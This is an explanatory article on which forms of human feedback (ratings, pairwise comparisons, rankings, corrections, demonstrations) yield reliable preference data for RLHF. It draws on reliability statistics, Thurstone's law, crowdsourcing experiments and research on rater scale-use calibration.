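# Which forms of human feedback produce the most reliable preference data

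## What forms does human feedback take, and what makes it reliable?

In machine learning, human feedback is information that people give about what an AI system does, which developers use to train the system. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for success. For example, no program can settle which of two explanations a child would follow more easily, but most people have a view, and developers can collect many such views. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) say the approach played a decisive part in steering large language models towards human objectives.

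If a person judges the same answer differently a week later, their judgment is poor training data. Psychologists and examiners faced this problem long before chatbots existed, and they developed the standard statistics for it. One of the most useful of these statistics is from 1910.

### One prompt, five records

Suppose the prompt is "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue", and a system has produced two answers. Answer A says in three plain sentences that sunlight contains every colour and that air scatters blue light more than red. Answer B is longer and friendlier, has a good joke in it, and tells the child that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, which is false. An annotator, the usual name for a person who labels data, could respond in any of five ways. (A ranking needs at least three items, so the system supplies a third answer, C, for that row.)

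| Feedback form | What the annotator does | What goes into the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating | Reads A alone and scores it from 1 to 7, then does the same for B | A: 6; B: 4 |
| Pairwise comparison | Reads A and B together and picks the better one, or calls a tie if the interface allows it | A over B |
| Ranking | Reads A, B and C and puts them in order | A, then C, then B |
| Correction | Edits B, taking out the sea and leaving the joke | B, and the edited B |
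| Demonstration | Writes an answer without starting from A or B | The prompt and the new answer |

The ratings record a two-point gap between A and B, though how much two points means depends on the person. The comparison records only which answer the person preferred, unless the interface also asks how much better it is. A ranking of three answers contains three pairwise choices, and a ranking of four would contain six. Kaufmann and colleagues describe some researchers who treat a corrected answer as a demonstration and others who propose treating it as a comparison that the corrected version wins. The correction also shows where the fault was, which a score does not. A demonstration doesn't evaluate A or B.

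The forms also differ in how much work they require. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that someone who scores one answer in isolation has no other answer to compare it with and must keep their scores consistent unaided. A ranking of several answers yields more information than a single comparison but takes more thought. Demonstrations require someone who can do the task. Lambert argues in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training with human feedback, that people can tell which of two answers is better long before they can write the better one. Lambert uses "ranking" to mean a pairwise comparison, as do Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) in *Peering Through Preferences*.

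Developers usually use such records to train a system through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The system generally starts by learning to imitate demonstrations. Annotators then judge the system's own answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements by taking a prompt and an answer and returning one number. For ratings, Bansal and colleagues rescaled the 1–7 scores to run from 0 to 1 and trained the reward model to match them as closely as possible. Comparisons don't include scores to match, so training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns pairwise choices into a score for each item, to push the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. Bansal and colleagues discarded ties because this method cannot learn from them. Finally, the system writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers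 more likely.

One shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the system directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. With either method, according to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise choices and treats ratings as secondary. Any flaws in the judgements carry over into training in both cases. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review of major RLHF papers, which found that most of their methodology sections gave no figures for how far annotators agreed.

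### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when someone repeats it. Validity is the degree to which it captures what it is meant to capture. Only the first has a neat formula. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, write it as a share of variance, variance being the standard measure of how widely numbers spread:

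reliability = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

One worked example uses six hypothetical patients whose spines bend by different amounts. The true differences between patients have a variance of 9.6, and measurement error adds 12.8, which is more than half of the total. The reliability is therefore 9.6 / 22.4, or 0.43.

Reliability therefore depends on the material as well as on the judges. If the six patients had been more alike, with a true variance of 4.8, the same instrument with the same error would have had a reliability of 0.27. Answers from a good language model can be very similar in quality, so low reliability on such answers does not by itself show that the annotators were careless.

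Validity is harder to establish. An annotator who believes that the sky reflects the sea would pick B as the more accurate answer every time, so the judgement would be repeatable but wrong. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case, in which an annotator always reads "helpful" as "informative" while the developer meant something else, such as emotional support. Repeat tests will not catch this, because the annotator's preference is stable even though it is for something other than what the developer meant.

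Raters on a panel can share the same error, so their averaged ratings can be reliable but misleading. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) re-examines 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated under the same instructions. For coherence, the averaged expert ratings had a reliability of 0.79 and the averaged crowd ratings 0.83. The correlation between the two sets of averages was only 0.04, where 1 means that scores rise and fall together and 0 means that they are unrelated. The crowd ratings varied with the news article being summarized and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so despite their high reliability they were little use for finding out which system wrote better summaries.

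Narayanan adds that the data do not prove the experts right. The experts' procedure also differed: they rated in two rounds, and in the second they could see one another's first scores. The dataset's makers reported that expert agreement rose from 0.41 to 0.71 between the rounds, on a coefficient where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts may have thought harder the second time, or they may have conformed, and there is no way to tell which from the coefficient.

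An unreliable measure cannot be very valid, because random error weakens its correlation with everything else. Its correlation with a perfect measure of the intended quality can be no higher than the square root of its reliability, so a measure with a reliability of 0.43 can reach a correlation of at most about 0.66. High reliability is therefore worth having, although it does not establish validity on its own.

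### Measuring agreement

Test–retest agreement is how often the same person gives the same judgement of the same material on two occasions. Clinical researchers often call this intra-rater reliability. It can vary widely. In a 2012 guide for health researchers, McHugh mentions a study of people reading bone-density X-rays in which the reliability of single readers ranged from 0.15 to 0.90.

Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same judgement. The simplest measure is a percentage. If two annotators judge 100 pairs of answers and make the same choice on 75, their agreement is 75%. McHugh treats the other 25% as error, because only one of two disagreeing raters can be correct. That reasoning may work for reading a laboratory slide, but it doesn't apply to preferences, where one parent may want an answer with a joke and another may want a shorter one without either being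 mistaken. Jacob Cohen, the statistician whose work McHugh explains, had already remarked that judgements typically come with no criterion of correctness.

Cohen's own worry was guessing. Two people who toss coins over a two-way choice will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa removes that part:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. With 75% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5, which means the annotators' agreement is halfway between chance and perfect. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative value means it is worse.

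Allowing ties changes how often annotators would agree by chance. If they may answer "A", "B" or "tie" and use the three equally often, two annotators guessing at random would agree only a third of the time, and the same 75% agreement now gives a kappa of 0.625. Real annotators may use the tie less. If they call one pair in ten a tie and split the rest evenly between A and B, chance agreement is 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.10², or about 0.415, and kappa is 0.57. Agreement percentages from studies with and without ties are therefore not directly comparable, even when they are equal.

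Some researchers give partial credit when only one side calls a tie. Bansal and colleagues counted half a point when one side said "equal" and the other chose an answer, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Two guessers who each call a tie with probability t, and otherwise choose evenly between the answers, will score (1 + t²) / 2 on average, which is never below 50%. On 500 comparisons, the study measured 62.7% agreement between one annotator and the majority of three others. If chance agreement is 50%, the corrected value is about 0.25, and a higher chance level would lower it further.

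Kappa also has problems. Its correction for chance assumes that raters guess on every item, independently, and at the same rates at which they actually used the categories. McHugh thinks none of these assumptions is warranted. The distortion is greatest when nearly all items fall into one category. McHugh cites a comparison of human and automated inspection of biological samples with 94.2% agreement but a kappa of only 0.555, and asks how researchers can tell from these two figures whether the raters are reliable. The same study also compared five technicians with a sixth and found only moderate kappas. McHugh concludes that kappa does not give a laboratory director enough information to tell good readings from a serious problem. Lopsided categories affect pairwise comparisons less than most tasks, provided the interface shuffles which answer appears first, because the choices then divide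 roughly evenly between the two positions. McHugh's advice to report both percent agreement and kappa seems right.

Scores on a scale need a different measure of agreement, because a 5 and a 6 are much closer than a 1 and a 7. The intraclass correlation is the share of the spread in scores that comes from real differences between the items. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, shows why the choice among its several versions matters. The "agreement" version counts a rater's general harshness or leniency as error, while the "consistency" version leaves it out. If one person scores three answers 3, 4 and 5, and another scores the same three 5, 6 and 7, the consistency version gives a perfect 1 and the agreement version gives one third.

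The right figure to use depends on how answers are assigned to raters. If both people rate every answer, the constant gap between their scores doesn't change the order of the answers. Large labelling projects often divide the answers among raters, so an answer may score 3 only because it went to the harsher rater. In the extreme case, where every answer has its own set of raters, ten Hove and colleagues note that harshness can't be separated from the rest of the error, so it all counts against reliability. Koo and Li roughly class values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and above 0.9 as excellent, but they also say there is no standard value for acceptable reliability.

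Split-half reliability can be calculated for final scores from any form of feedback. The researcher randomly divides the judgements or the judges into two halves, scores every item using each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Because each half has only half the data, this correlation understates the reliability of the full set, so researchers usually adjust it upwards with the Spearman-Brown formula.

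### One judgement, many judgements, an hour of work

That formula is the one from 1910, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in the same year. If a single judgement has reliability R₁, the average of k such judgements has reliability

Rₖ = k × R₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × R₁)

k is 2 for split halves, so a raw correlation of 0.6 becomes 0.75. Averaging over more people has a larger effect. *PainterBench* (2026), a benchmark of drawings by language models, takes its target from an earlier collection in which 50 people rated the creativity of 11,075 human drawings. Two ratings of the same drawing correlated at only 0.39. The typical drawing had eight ratings, and their average has a reliability of 8 × 0.39 / (1 + 7 × 0.39), or 0.84.

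Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested whether the prediction holds. They took a well-known set of 353 word pairs, which 13 people had scored for similarity of meaning, and collected two new rounds of 13 ratings per pair. Agreement between the new rounds was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. Using just two ratings per pair, the formula closely predicted how agreement rose as more ratings were averaged. Averaging works because independent errors cancel, but it doesn't remove errors that the judges share, so a highly reliable average can still be wrong.

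A claim that one feedback form is "more reliable" than another may refer to different quantities. One is the reliability of a single judgement, which describes the labelling process, and also the training data when only one annotator judges each pair of answers. Another is the reliability of the final scores after many judgements, which can be high even when single judgements are poor. Wong and Paritosh complain that researchers often publish the single-judgement figure for data that is used only as averages, and they ask for both figures.

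The third quantity is reliability per hour of work, which can rank forms of feedback in the opposite order from the other two. Suppose one form takes a minute per judgement and has a single-judgement reliability of 0.5, while another takes twenty seconds and has a reliability of 0.35. In three minutes, an annotator can make three judgements of an item with the slow form, for a combined reliability of 0.75, or nine with the quick one, for 0.83. The quick form therefore produces more reliable data in the same time, even though each judgement is less reliable. This is harder to calculate for comparisons, because each judgement involves reading two answers and gives information about both.

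The figures in published studies are often not enough for any of these calculations. Bansal and colleagues report 62.7% agreement for pairwise choices and an average difference of 1.08 points for ratings on a 1–7 scale. These figures cannot show which form is more reliable. The first is a share of matching choices, where higher is better and guessing earns about half. The second is a distance in scale points, where lower is better and the result of guessing depends on how people use the scale. Two people who pick at random from all seven points will differ by 2.3 on average, which makes 1.08 look good. If they pick at random among 5, 6 and 7, they will differ by 0.9, which makes 1.08 look worse than guessing. About 80% of answers in the study scored above 4, so the right baseline lies between those two values. Converting the ratings to a percentage of exact matches would not help much, because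 raters have far more ways to disagree with seven options than with two. A fair test has to turn both forms into scores for the same items and compute the same statistic on each, preferably split-half reliability, with the annotators' time held equal.

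## Why would comparing two answers be more reliable than scoring each one?

The usual argument for comparisons is that people make smaller errors when they compare two answers than when they score each one alone. Even if that is true, a choice between two answers contains less information than two scores, so comparisons are more reliable only if the errors are small enough to make up for the loss. The mathematics for working this out goes back to the 1927 work of Louis Thurstone, a University of Chicago psychologist who wanted to measure things like the quality of handwriting.

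### Thurstone's law

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts from the fact that someone who compares the same two handwriting specimens on several occasions will sometimes change their mind about which is better. Thurstone's explanation was that the impression each specimen makes varies around a typical value, and the person picks whichever specimen looks better at that moment.

Thurstone defined the scale so that the impressions of each specimen follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose answer A has a typical quality of S_A and its impressions have a standard deviation of σ_A, and likewise for B. Then

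P(A chosen over B) = Φ( (S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) )

The top of the fraction is the true gap in quality. The bottom is the noise in the difference between the two impressions, and r is the correlation between their errors. Φ, the normal distribution function, turns the result into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

Suppose A is truly 1 point better than B, each impression has a noise of 1 point, and the errors are unrelated. The noise in the difference is √2, or about 1.41 points, so the annotator picks A with probability Φ(1/1.41), or about 76%. If the answers are rated separately and each rating has a noise of 1.5 points, the noise in the difference is 2.12 points. By the same formula, A then gets the higher score about 68% of the time, ignoring ties from rounding.

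One possible reason the noise would be 1.5 in one case and 1 in the other is the correlation r. Thurstone pointed out that a person in a generous mood will see both specimens as slightly better than usual, and an error that raises both doesn't affect the choice between them. If the errors correlate at 0.56, a noise of 1.5 per answer gives the 76% above. An annotator's harshness or leniency cancels out in the same way. Thurstone also described an opposite effect, in which a very fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative and increases the noise. For complicated specimens such as handwriting and children's drawings, Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero.

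If r is zero, comparisons need some other advantage, most likely that the annotator doesn't have to turn an impression into a number. If the impression has a noise of 1 and converting it to a number adds independent noise of 1.12, the combined noise would be the 1.5.

The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models, is a close relative from 1952. It replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

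P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

s_A and s_B are the two answers' scores, in units that account for the noise. The two formulas give almost the same predictions. If people choose the higher-scoring answer 76% of the time at a given score gap, doubling the gap raises that to 92% under Thurstone's formula and 91% under Bradley–Terry.

Both formulas require quality to be a single quantity. An annotator might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for its joke, and C to A for its length, and no three scores can reproduce all three preferences. Both formulas also require errors in different judgements to be independent, which they aren't if an annotator always favours the longer answer.

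Pooling many people's choices also assumes that they judge on the same scale. Thurstone considered this reasonable unless the group was "split in some curious way", with prejudices for or against particular features. Preferences about AI answers may well be split this way. If 60% of annotators always choose the answer with a joke and 40% never do, the pooled data look the same as if every annotator chose it 60% of the time.

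The simplest version of Thurstone's law, and the Bradley–Terry model as developers normally use it, also treat every answer as equally ambiguous. Another of Thurstone's 1927 papers, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, gives an example where this assumption leads to a mistake. Of three specimens, A, B and C, each is 1.5 times as ambiguous as the one before. People pick B over A 71% of the time and C over B 71% of the time, so an analyst who assumed they were equally ambiguous would call the two gaps equal, when the second is actually 1.5 times as large as the first. Thurstone warned against making that assumption without testing it.

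### The information in a rating

A strong argument for ratings is that they provide more information than comparisons. Rating ten answers implies an order for all 45 possible pairs, while one comparison gives the order of only one pair. Ratings also show how far apart the answers are and whether they are any good. Comparisons can't show whether answers are good, because one answer wins even when both are terrible, and adding five points to every answer's score would leave every predicted choice unchanged.

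*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) sets out the argument for scoring formally. Ratings can be sorted into an order, but the ratings can't be recovered from that order. By the data-processing inequality, processing data never adds information, so an analyst who has only the orders cannot do better than one who has the ratings. This argument is valid if the orders people give directly are exactly as noisy as the orders that come from sorting their ratings. The case for comparisons depends on the direct orders being less noisy.

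Comparisons need to be less noisy than ratings, but by less than 45 to 1 might suggest. The 45 orders all come from the same ten ratings, so one lucky score for a bad answer can make several of its nine orders wrong at once. It is fairer to calculate how precisely each kind of judgement places the answers on the scale. When two answers are close in quality, choosing between them gives 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in a numerical estimate of the gap with the same noise. At equal noise, it takes about 157 comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs, to match 100 ratings.

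In the example, the noise level is 1 for comparisons and 1.5 for ratings. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of the noise, so the extra noise alone multiplies the number of ratings needed by 2.25. Overall, 100 comparisons give as much information as about 143 ratings. Comparisons are more informative per judgement when rating noise is more than about 1.25 times comparison noise. But if a comparison takes twice as long as a rating because there are two answers to read, ratings in this example give more information per minute.

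Comparisons also provide less information when two answers differ widely in quality, because seeing the same answer win almost every time reveals little about how far apart they are. When the better answer wins 98% of the time, the choice contains only about 13% of the information in a numerical estimate of the gap.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved a general result about this trade-off. They considered the best possible method of estimating the scores and asked how large its average squared error could be in the worst case. With ratings, the error per answer is σ_c² × d/n. With comparisons it is σ² × d/n, multiplied by a factor that lies somewhere between two limits, b_ℓ and b_u. Comparisons are certain to have the smaller error when

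b_u(σ, B) × σ² < σ_c²

and ratings are certain to have it when b_ℓ(σ, B) × σ² > σ_c². The symbols mean the following:

- d is the number of answers and n is the number of judgements, which the researcher spreads evenly over the answers or pairs.
- σ_c is the noise in one rating.
- σ is the noise in one comparison, meaning the noise in the whole difference. In the example it is 1.41, not 1.
- B is the limit on how far true quality can lie from the average, in either direction.
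- b_ℓ and b_u depend only on σ and B.

Both errors contain the same d/n, so the number of answers and the number of judgements don't affect which method is better, provided there are enough judgements for the theorem to apply. The choice depends only on the two noise levels and the range of quality, so a small pilot can settle it for a large project. In 2014, Shah and colleagues recommended collecting a few judgements of each kind on material with known answers and measuring the noise. Preferences have no known answers, so a pilot for them would have to rely on repeated judgements.

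The theorem is much less useful as a threshold, because it leaves a wide range of noise levels undecided. Under the explicit constants in the 2014 version, if B and σ are both 1, comparisons are guaranteed to beat ratings only when rating noise is about 100 times comparison noise. Even when all the answers are nearly equal in quality, which suits comparisons best, the ratio has to be about 9. Lee and Courtade's *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons* later improved the lower limits, but those determine when ratings are guaranteed to beat comparisons. For realistic noise levels, the rougher calculation above, with its break-even point at 1.25, is a better guide.

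### Seven tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and colleagues also measured the noise. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, with 100 workers per task at 20 cents each. Workers were randomly assigned to either give a number for each item, such as a person's age in years, or see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. To make the results comparable, the researchers turned the numbers into orders by comparing each worker's answers to consecutive questions, and counted a tie as half an error.

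| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, giving numbers | Median time, comparing | Median time, giving numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between US cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
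| Taglines for a product | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of image search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing two items produced fewer errors than scoring each one in six of the seven tasks, so ranking items by people's scores is not equivalent to asking people which is better. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't compare two things by scoring each one in their heads and then subtracting.

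The size of the advantage varies a lot between tasks, though. If every pair within a task had the same gap, the error rates would imply that numbers were about 1.6 times as noisy as comparisons for circles and 1.5 times as noisy for piano notes, which is enough to pass the break-even point. For ages, distances and spelling, the ratio would be between 1.1 and 1.3. Unequal gaps would change these ratios, so they are only a rough guide.

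The taglines and the search results are the tasks most like judging AI answers, and the only two in which workers used a rating scale. They rated taglines out of 10 and relevance out of 100. Neither task has a correct answer, so the "errors" are the share of judgements on which workers disagreed. Comparisons did slightly better on relevance and slightly worse on taglines. Workers hardly agreed about taglines with either method, since they disagreed 44% of the time with comparisons and 42% with ratings, and chance alone would give 50%. The best result for comparisons came from circles, where a worker can look from one to the other.

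Comparisons did better against numerical answers in an earlier version of the table. In 2014, Shah and colleagues reported a 46% error rate for city distances given as numbers, rather than the later version's 20%, and a slightly lower error rate for comparisons on taglines, at 29% against 31%.

Comparing took less time over the whole task, but the workers who compared may also have given fewer answers. If each item appeared in only one pair, they gave half as many answers as the workers who gave numbers. Comparing would then have taken between 11% less time per answer (for ages) and 47% more (for taglines). Taglines were probably slower to compare because workers had to read and think about two pieces of text.

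For three tasks, the researchers also combined the judgements of five randomly chosen workers into final scores, and repeated this 100 times. On spelling, the two methods had almost the same squared error, 0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for numeric ratings. On piano notes, comparisons had the lower error, 0.444 against 0.508. Comparisons also ordered the items more accurately on both tasks, as measured by Kendall's tau, where 1 is the right order and 0 is no better than chance. Comparisons had a tau of 0.28 on spelling and 0.51 on piano notes, while numeric ratings had 0.13 and 0.30.

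The third task, city distances, shows the biggest difference, 0.55 against 0.085, but the 0.085 is doubtful. A tau of 0.085 means about 46% of pairs are in the wrong order, which matches the 2014 error rate. The researchers later revised that rate to 20%, but the combined scores stayed the same in every version.

The 2015 paper concluded from the table that σ is smaller than σ_c. In the 2016 journal version, Shah and colleagues corrected this to σ < √2 × σ_c, because an order that comes from two ratings contains the noise of both. The corrected, weaker claim is that one comparison orders a pair more accurately than two ratings do. It remains open whether comparisons give better final scores for the same number of judgements, which depends on how much less noisy they are.

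### Scoring one thing at a time

Psychologists had known for decades that people are bad at placing single items on a scale. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviews experiments on this. In one, listeners heard a tone and had to identify it by number. They never made mistakes when there were only two or three different tones and rarely did with four, but they made mistakes often with five or more. Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitch barely helped.

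Miller measured performance in bits. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely options, and each further bit doubles the number of options. Across pitch, loudness, saltiness, length and other qualities, the average limit was 2.6 bits, or about 6.5 categories. A perfect seven-point rating would contain 2.8 bits, so Miller thought the popularity of seven-point scales was fairly sound, at least for pitch. A finer scale may not help much. When people judged a pointer's position, those who could answer with any number from 0 to 100 conveyed no more information than those limited to the positions in use.

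These limits apply to things that vary in one respect. When tones varied in six respects and listeners rated each respect separately, the total rose to 7.2 bits, or about 150 categories. AI answers also vary in many respects, but an overall rating, unlike the listeners' separate ratings, combines them all on one scale. The 2.6-bit figure is therefore only suggestive for ratings of text.

People who cannot identify a tone on its own can easily tell it from a neighbouring tone. Stewart, Brown and Chater, in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (2005), cite a finding that numerical estimates of magnitude vary roughly a hundred times as much as fine discriminations between the same stimuli. They argue that the problem lies in turning an impression into a response, not in perception, which fits the idea that this conversion is noisy. The crowdsourcing results suggest that scoring reduces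 reliability far less for everyday judgements.

Stewart and colleagues go further and argue that people have no dependable internal scale and instead judge each item by its difference from the one before. Responses in these experiments do depend on earlier items. People respond as if the current item were closer to the previous one than it really is, and their responses shift slightly away from items further back.

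One experiment used eight levels of loudness, with each sound randomly either a pure tone or a hiss. The previous sound had less influence on the response when the two sounds were of different types. Accuracy also fell in those cases, as one would expect if people had been relying on the previous sound. If the previous sound had merely biased an otherwise good absolute judgement, accuracy should have improved.

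An annotator working through a queue of answers may do something similar, scoring a mediocre answer higher after a good one than after a bad one. This could also have slightly biased the Mechanical Turk test against ratings. The researchers derived their orderings from ratings of consecutive questions, and a pull towards the previous item would make the ratings in each pair closer together.

Other psychologists dispute the theory. In *Is absolute identification always relative?*, Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007) found that people were more accurate after a large jump between items, which the model could predict only by predicting other effects less well. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement when its parameters are better fitted, though it underestimates the size. In *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, Guest, Adelman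 and Kent asked people to state the size of the jump from one line length to the next. People did this badly, and their errors followed a different pattern from the ones they made when identifying single lines. Guest and colleagues think the evidence weighs slightly against the relative account but call the matter contentious.

For anyone collecting ratings, the sequence effects matter more than their explanation. A rival model, in which people do remember the two ends of the scale, also reproduces them. Comparisons may be affected too, since Stewart and colleagues mention the same pull towards earlier items when people judge relative intensity. If every annotator sees the items in the same order, their judgements will share the same sequence error, and averaging cannot remove it. Shuffling the order separately for each annotator turns much of that error into random noise.

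## How differently do people use the same rating scale, and can the difference be corrected?

Shuffling the answers doesn't help when two annotators hold the same opinion and give it different numbers. One person's 5 may mean "adequate" and another's may mean "very good". Survey researchers call these differences scale-use heterogeneity, and a simple model covers most of them:

rating = shift + stretch × opinion + error, rounded to a point on the scale

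The shift is how lenient or harsh a person is in general, and the stretch is how widely they spread their scores. A one-point difference of opinion becomes two points on the scale for someone with a stretch of 2, but only 0.4 points for someone with a stretch of 0.4, and rounding often erases a difference that small.

Suppose two annotators have the same opinion of six answers, but the second always scores two points higher on a 1–7 scale.

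| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First annotator | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Second annotator | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The two annotators never give an answer the same score, so their exact agreement is zero and their Cohen's kappa is −0.16, which is worse than chance. But they agree on all 15 pairs that the six answers form. They prefer the same answer in 14 pairs, and in the other pair each annotator gives both answers the same score.

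The scale also has a ceiling. If the first annotator gave a seventh answer a 6, the second would need to give it an 8 but could only give it a 7. The two best answers would then have the same score from the second annotator, and no later correction could separate them.

### The cost of pooling raters

Shifts make comparisons less reliable when different annotators score answers A and B. In the earlier example, where A is truly 1 point better than B and each rating has a noise of 1.5 points, one annotator who scores both puts them in the right order about 68% of the time. Suppose instead that two annotators score one answer each, and that annotators' shifts have a standard deviation of 1 point. Each score then has a variance of 1.5² + 1², or 3.25. The difference between the two scores has a variance of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 2.55, so the scores are in the right order Φ(1/2.55), or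 about 65%, of the time. If the shifts had a standard deviation of 2 points, this would fall to 61%.

A project can recover the three percentage points by averaging over more annotators, which reduces the effect of their shifts along with the noise. But the shifts raise the variance from 2.25 to 3.25, so the project needs 44% more ratings to reach the same precision.

Annotators with a larger stretch have more influence on the average score. Suppose one annotator thinks A is 1 point better and has a stretch of 1.6, while another thinks B is 2 points better and has a stretch of 0.4. The first annotator's scores favour A by 1.6 points and the second's favour B by 0.8, so A has the higher average even though the preference for B was stronger.

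### Measuring shift and stretch with grey circles

Ordinary ratings can't show whether a person who gives high scores is lenient or likes the answers. Economists have the same problem with surveys of happiness. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) addressed it by adding calibration questions, which are designed to have the same true answer for everyone. Any consistent difference in people's answers to these questions should come from how they use the scale.

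The researchers recruited Americans on Mechanical Turk in 2022 and kept the 3,358 who passed strict quality checks. Respondents rated their own lives in 33 respects, such as happiness and anxiety, by moving a slider from 0 to 100. They also answered 18 calibration questions on the same scale. Nine were visual, such as "How dark is this circle?" The other nine were vignettes, which asked respondents to imagine themselves in a briefly described situation, such as having a good or a poor memory, and rate it.

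People who gave higher numbers to the pictures also tended to give higher numbers to their own lives. The correlation was only 0.12, but the darkness of a circle has nothing to do with happiness, so this is decent evidence that some people give higher numbers in general. The correlation between vignette ratings and life ratings was 0.39, which is harder to interpret. Respondents had been told to imagine that everything else in their lives stayed the same, so a happy person may have had good reason to rate the imagined situation higher.

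Benjamin and colleagues then estimated each person's shift and stretch relative to the average respondent. They measured both from a point near 60 on the scale, because that made the two unrelated to each other:

rating = 60 + shift + stretch × (average person's rating − 60) + error

Raters' shifts up or down the scale had a standard deviation of 7.9 points. Their stretches, or how widely they spread their ratings, fell between 0.4 and 1.6 in 95% of cases. Someone at the top of that range spreads ratings of the same material four times as widely as someone at the bottom.

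A rater's shift and stretch can partly cancel. Someone with a shift of +8 and a stretch of 0.7 will give 89 to something the average person rates at 90, so they look like a typical rater, but they will give 47 to something the average person rates at 30. How much people's scale use differs therefore depends on the quality of the material. The difference is about 8 points for material the average person rates at 60, where only the shifts matter, and about 14 points for material rated at 20, where the stretches also contribute.

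On a 1–7 scale, 8 points out of 100 is about half a point and 14 is a little under one, so the 1-point shift in the pooling example somewhat overstates the problem. Random error was larger than either, at roughly 18 points out of 100 for a typical person. Calibration cannot remove that error, though averaging can reduce it. Adjusting for both random error and differences in scale use cut the variance of people's well-being scores by more than half, but about four fifths of the reduction came from random error and only one fifth from scale use.

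Scale use was weakly related to demographics. With other characteristics held equal, people who attended religious services more than once a week had shifts about 3 points higher than people who never went, and unemployed people had slightly larger stretches than people in full-time work. Together, the measured characteristics explained 7% of the variance in shift and 14% in stretch.

### How the correction works

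To make the correction, the researchers first average all respondents' answers to each calibration question, which gives a common scale. For each person, they then fit a straight line relating that person's answers to the averages. The slope of the line is the stretch, and its height gives the shift.

They use the line to predict what the person would report for something of average quality, then compare that prediction with the person's actual answer. If the average is 55, the predicted report for a person with a shift of +8 and a stretch of 0.7 is 64.5, so an answer of 70 is only 5.5 points above the prediction. Subtracting the prediction removes the shift, but a full correction would also divide by the stretch.

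With 18 questions, each person's stretch is estimated too imprecisely to divide by. The typical error was 0.27, and some estimates were so close to zero that dividing by them would have produced absurd scores. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages, variances and correlations for whole groups rather than individual scores.

Annotators can be calibrated more precisely than survey respondents because they may score hundreds of answers. Ten times as many calibration questions would cut the error in the stretch to about 0.09. But calibration would have to continue throughout the project, because the shift is less stable than the stretch. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the same questions again, typically seven weeks later, 89% of the variance in stretch had persisted, but only 55% of the variance in shift had.

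Calibration questions about grey circles also can't fully replace questions about the material being rated. In a follow-up survey with 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, about three fifths of the variation in how people used the scale was general across topics and the rest was specific to the topic, so an annotator who is harsh about grammar may be lenient about jokes.

As a test, the researchers asked people to rate their height from 0 to 100 and to give it in feet and inches. After adjustment, the standardised relationship between the two rose from 0.49 to 0.85 for height, and from 0.40 to 0.91 for weight. These gains are encouraging but overstate the effect of the scale-use correction, because the adjusted figures also allow for random error. The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026), from a meeting where the researchers presented newer data, reports smaller gains in correlation,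 from 0.49 to 0.60 for height and from 0.23 to 0.51 for weight.

The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two economists review the work in 2025 and published their objections in *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025). Caspar Kaiser's main worry about the evidence was the sample of American Mechanical Turk workers, and he wanted to see the results repeated in other countries and in traditional survey panels. He also asked for a direct comparison with the standard correction. Alberto Prati's main worry was that a large survey might have room for only two or three calibration questions, and it was unclear how well the method would work with so few.

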